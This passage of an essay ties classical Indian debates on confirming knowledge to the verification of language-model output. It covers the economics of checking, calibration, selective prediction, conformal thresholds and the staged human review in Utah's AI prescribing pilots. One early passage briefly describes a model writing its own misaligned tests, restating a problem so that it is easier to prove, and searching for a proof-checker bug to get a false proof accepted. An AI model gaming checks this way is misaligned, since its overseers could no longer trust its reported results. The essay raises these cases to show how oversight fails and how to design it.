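Kumārila said that carrying water only gives a person one more cognition. The same is true of seeing the word "passed" on a screen. A programmer trusts whoever wrote the expected results, and a NabaOS user trusts the email search. A mathematician who uses Lean trusts the kernel, the computer and their own reading of the statement. A second kernel or another referee is one more thing to trust, so none of these checks ends Kumārila's regress.

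A fallible check can still add a great deal of support if it seldom fails on the same answers as the model. There is good reason to expect this of a proof checker's kernel. A language model may accept a false lemma because it resembles many true ones in its training text, whereas the kernel has no training text and applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar steps. An email search likewise counts messages in a database, so its errors are mostly unrelated to the model's. This supports the weaker form of Śāntarakṣita's reply to Kumārila, that the confirming experience has fewer ways to go wrong, and adds that those ways are different.

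The independence of these checks is easy to lose. If a model misunderstands a task and then writes both the program and the tests, the tests will check for the wrong behavior. Similarly, if it leaves a condition out of a formal statement and then proves that statement, it has proved something other than what was asked. The reviewers of the Riemann hypothesis proof avoided this by using a definition that was already in Mathlib, so the model could not make the problem easier by restating it.

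Repeated attempts can also defeat a check. Suppose a set of tests passes only one wrong program in a thousand. If a model submits 10,000 wrong programs, about ten will pass, and a user who sees only those will think the tests have confirmed them. Similarly, an ordinary mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug in the proof checker's kernel, but a system that keeps searching for anything the kernel will accept may find the bug. A second kernel with different code helps because a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each.

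## Deciding which answers to check

The second round of First Proof needed 30 mathematicians to referee 39 solutions. Few users of a language model could arrange checking on that scale, so they have to decide which answers to check and which to accept unchecked. A model's confidence can guide them, but how good that confidence has to be depends on whether they can make every worthwhile check or only a fixed number.

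### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right, that an unnoticed error costs L, and that a check which finds every error costs c. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, while checking it costs c whatever the result. It therefore pays to check when

(1 − p) × L > c

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c ÷ L. If an error costs 100 and a check costs 5, the cut-off is 0.95. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected loss of 10, so checking it saves 5 on average. At 98% the expected loss is only 2, and a check wastes 3. If an error costs 1,000, the cut-off rises to 0.995. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the practice of withholding uncertain answers to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957, long before language models.

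Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only half of them, it saves half as much, and the cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Finding an error also helps little if nobody can correct it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore separates the chance that an answer is wrong from the value of reviewing it, and one of its measures counts a repair only under rules fixed in advance.

The rule works badly with an overconfident model. Suppose a model states 0.98 for every answer but is right 82% of the time, roughly as Sánchez found for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who believes the 0.98 checks nothing, expecting to lose 2 per answer when the actual expected loss is 18. Over 100 answers, the expected loss is 1,800, while checking them all would have cost 500. Underconfidence does less damage, because an unnecessary check wastes no more than its own price, while a missing check can cost nearly as much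 as an error. If a model is right 98% of the time but states 0.90, the user pays 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

Once the user had corrected the figure with a sample of graded answers, the rule would require checking every answer, since none appears safer than the rest.

### When the number of checks is fixed

Checking an answer prevents an average loss of (1 − p) × L. If L is the same for every answer, a reviewer who has time for only 20 checks a day does best to check the 20 answers most likely to be wrong. Finding them requires only that the confidence figures put the answers in the right order, so the figures don't need to be calibrated.

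For example, the invented model answered five of its ten questions wrongly. Its two least confident answers, at 0.2, were both wrong, so a reviewer who could check only two answers would find two errors by choosing those. With the inflated confidences, which ran from 0.90 to 0.99, the reviewer would choose the same two answers. The version with a confidence of 0.5 in every answer was perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer would have to choose at random and would find one error on average.

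Ranking answers by confidence is no longer enough when some errors cause larger losses than others. Suppose that one answer has a 90% chance of being right and an error in it would cause a loss of 100, while another has a 60% chance and an error would cause a loss of 20. The expected losses are 10 and 8, so the reviewer should check the more confident answer. If the model inflates its figures to 99% and 90%, the order stays the same, but the expected losses appear to be 1 and 2, and the reviewer checks the less confident answer instead. An employer also can't work out from a ranking whether 20 checks a day are enough.

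### Accepting only the confident answers

A system can also answer only the questions on which its confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes performance in terms of coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if the system tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage.

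*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a curve for a small open model on 1,218 test prompts. The last column below adds the total cost if a person perfectly checks all the other answers, using the invented prices of 100 for an error and 5 for a check:

| Accepted unchecked | Answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
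| None | 0 | 0 | – | 6,090 |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% | 3,955 |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 3,715 |
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% | 8,900 |

The least confident fifth of the answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, while a random fifth would have contained about 18. When the cost of missed errors is included, checking only that fifth costs much less than checking every answer or none.

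The area under the curve is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it was 0.013, compared with 0.003 for a perfect ranking of the same answers and about 0.073 for a random one. In Phalod's experiment with Qwen-7B, ranking answers by P(True) instead of the per-token score reduced the area from 0.364 to 0.143 on science questions, but only from 0.416 to 0.371 on questions that invite misconceptions. Areas from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on how often a model is wrong as well as on how well it ranks its answers.

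The small model's uncertain answers could go to another model instead of a person. The researchers tried this with a second open model, Gemma 4 31B-it, but it was right on only 37 of the 89 prompts that the small model got wrong, so even choosing perfectly which prompts to pass on would have left 52 errors.

### Thresholds that carry a guarantee

A hospital or bank may want a promise that errors will stay below some limit. Conformal methods use a sample of questions with known answers to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. In the basic version, the system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one:

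1. Give the model 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and record the probability it gives to the right option each time.
2. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose that it is 0.10.
3. For each new question, keep every option to which the model gives at least 0.10.

The set then has at least a 90% chance of containing the right option. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model gives its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated, although a poor model will often return large sets. For the capital of Australia, a model that gives Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.15 would keep both, so the user would know to look it up.

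The 90% is an average over all questions and may not hold for the sets a user most wants to trust. If half of the sets contain a single option, all the failures could be among them, in which case 20% of those single answers would be wrong.

A guarantee about accepted answers needs a different calculation. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the highest error rate the user will tolerate and looks for a cut-off that keeps the true error rate, not just the rate in the sample, within that limit. If 1% of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so an error-free sample of that size supports a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, the 427 error-free answers in the table support a limit of about 0.7%, but only if the 35% cut-off was chosen in advance. Anyone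 who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one needs stronger evidence.

These guarantees no longer hold when the questions change. If the sample was about capitals and users start asking about villages, the right option will more often be near the bottom of the ranking, and the argument about the 100 places fails. The system may not show this, because new questions come without answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds with a labelled sample but claims no conformal guarantee for them under such a change. A new version of the model can cause the same problem, which is the subject of *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026). *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls risk separately for each group of questions,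 which should help when users ask more questions of a known kind, but not when they ask a new kind.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system chooses from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that any case needing another kind of medicine goes to a clinician. This is selective answering based on the type of case rather than the system's confidence.

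Physicians check less as the system builds up a record. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, agree on the order of the stages but not on the details:

| Stage | According to ASCO AI in Oncology | According to the company |
|---|---|---|
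| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians do this independently |
| Second stage, up to 500 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| After that | A physician reviews a sample each week | A physician reviews 10% each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

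The company says moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are modest requirements. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a group of 100. Nolla Health also says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the 95% target is slightly below the system's reported performance.

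Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription was right. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that physicians agreed with its system in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. The system would have missed a 95% target on the first figure and met it on the second. Yesil adds that agreement shows a system follows the usual protocol but doesn't show that patients avoid harm over time. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under evaluation, which makes sense here because reviewers' mistakes also affect patients.

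Utah has set stricter terms for another pilot, which renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A record can also take a long time to build. After about three months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

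### Familiarity and the record

Utah lets the system prescribe alone once physicians have confirmed enough of its earlier decisions. The Buddhist philosopher Kamalaśīla similarly held that an experienced coin expert could trust a judgment made at a glance.

But the coin expert learned from outcomes, while physicians in the pilot mostly compare the system's judgment with their own. The patients' weekly check-ins are closer to Kamalaśīla's successful action, since they show whether the treatment is working. Utah also keeps checking a sample, whereas Kamalaśīla thought a familiar perception needed no confirmation. Utah's policy is safer, because an expert who stops checking coins will not notice when counterfeiters improve.

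Familiarity also covers only cases like the earlier ones. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. A good record with adult acne would be little evidence that the service is reliable for teenagers or for birth control. A regulator would have to ask, as Kamalaśīla did, what makes the new cases similar to the old ones.

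### What a small sample misses

Suppose that the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong, which makes about ten errors. The table assumes that a physician recognises every error in a random sample:

| Prescriptions checked | Errors found, on average | Errors missed | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding none if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 82% | 36% |
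| 50 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A 10% sample therefore misses nine errors out of ten and finds none in more than a third of months. It does little to protect individual patients but is good at detecting a large rise in the error rate. Under the cost rule, with the same invented prices, checking any one of these prescriptions just to catch an error in it is not worthwhile, because the check costs 5 and the expected loss is only 1. The sample is worth its cost because it shows whether the system is still reliable enough to go unchecked. Jayanta defended later confirmation similarly, saying that it teaches people which sources to trust.

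Checking the least confident answers would find more errors than checking a random sample, but it would not show how often the confident answers are wrong, so a programme that has the resources for both should use both.

### When full checking should return

Kumārila thought that overriding cognitions usually arise without effort. Some prescribing errors do become apparent this way, as when a patient develops a rash. The company says that a physician will review every side effect. But a patient whose acne clears slowly on the wrong cream may never complain, so only checking a random sample is likely to reveal the mistake.

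ABC News lists targets for moving to the next stage but none for going back. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) likewise sets no error rate that would restore full review, although the state can end the arrangement at any time. Officials may hesitate to end a whole programme over a few bad prescriptions, so a rule for going back one stage would be easier to use.

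Such a rule could depend on the number of errors in the sample. Suppose full review resumed whenever a monthly sample of 100 answers contained three or more errors. A system with a 1% error rate would trigger it in about 8% of months, and one whose error rate had risen to 5% would trigger it in about 88%. If two errors were enough, the system with the 5% error rate would trigger full review in 96% of months, but the one with the 1% rate would also trigger it in about a quarter of months.

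Full checking should resume after some changes, even if nobody has found an error. A new version of the model, a new medicine or a younger group of patients makes the old record less relevant, just as a conformal guarantee no longer holds when the questions change. Full checking should also resume after a single serious injury, because waiting for a second to confirm the pattern would be far worse than having to review the next hundred prescriptions.
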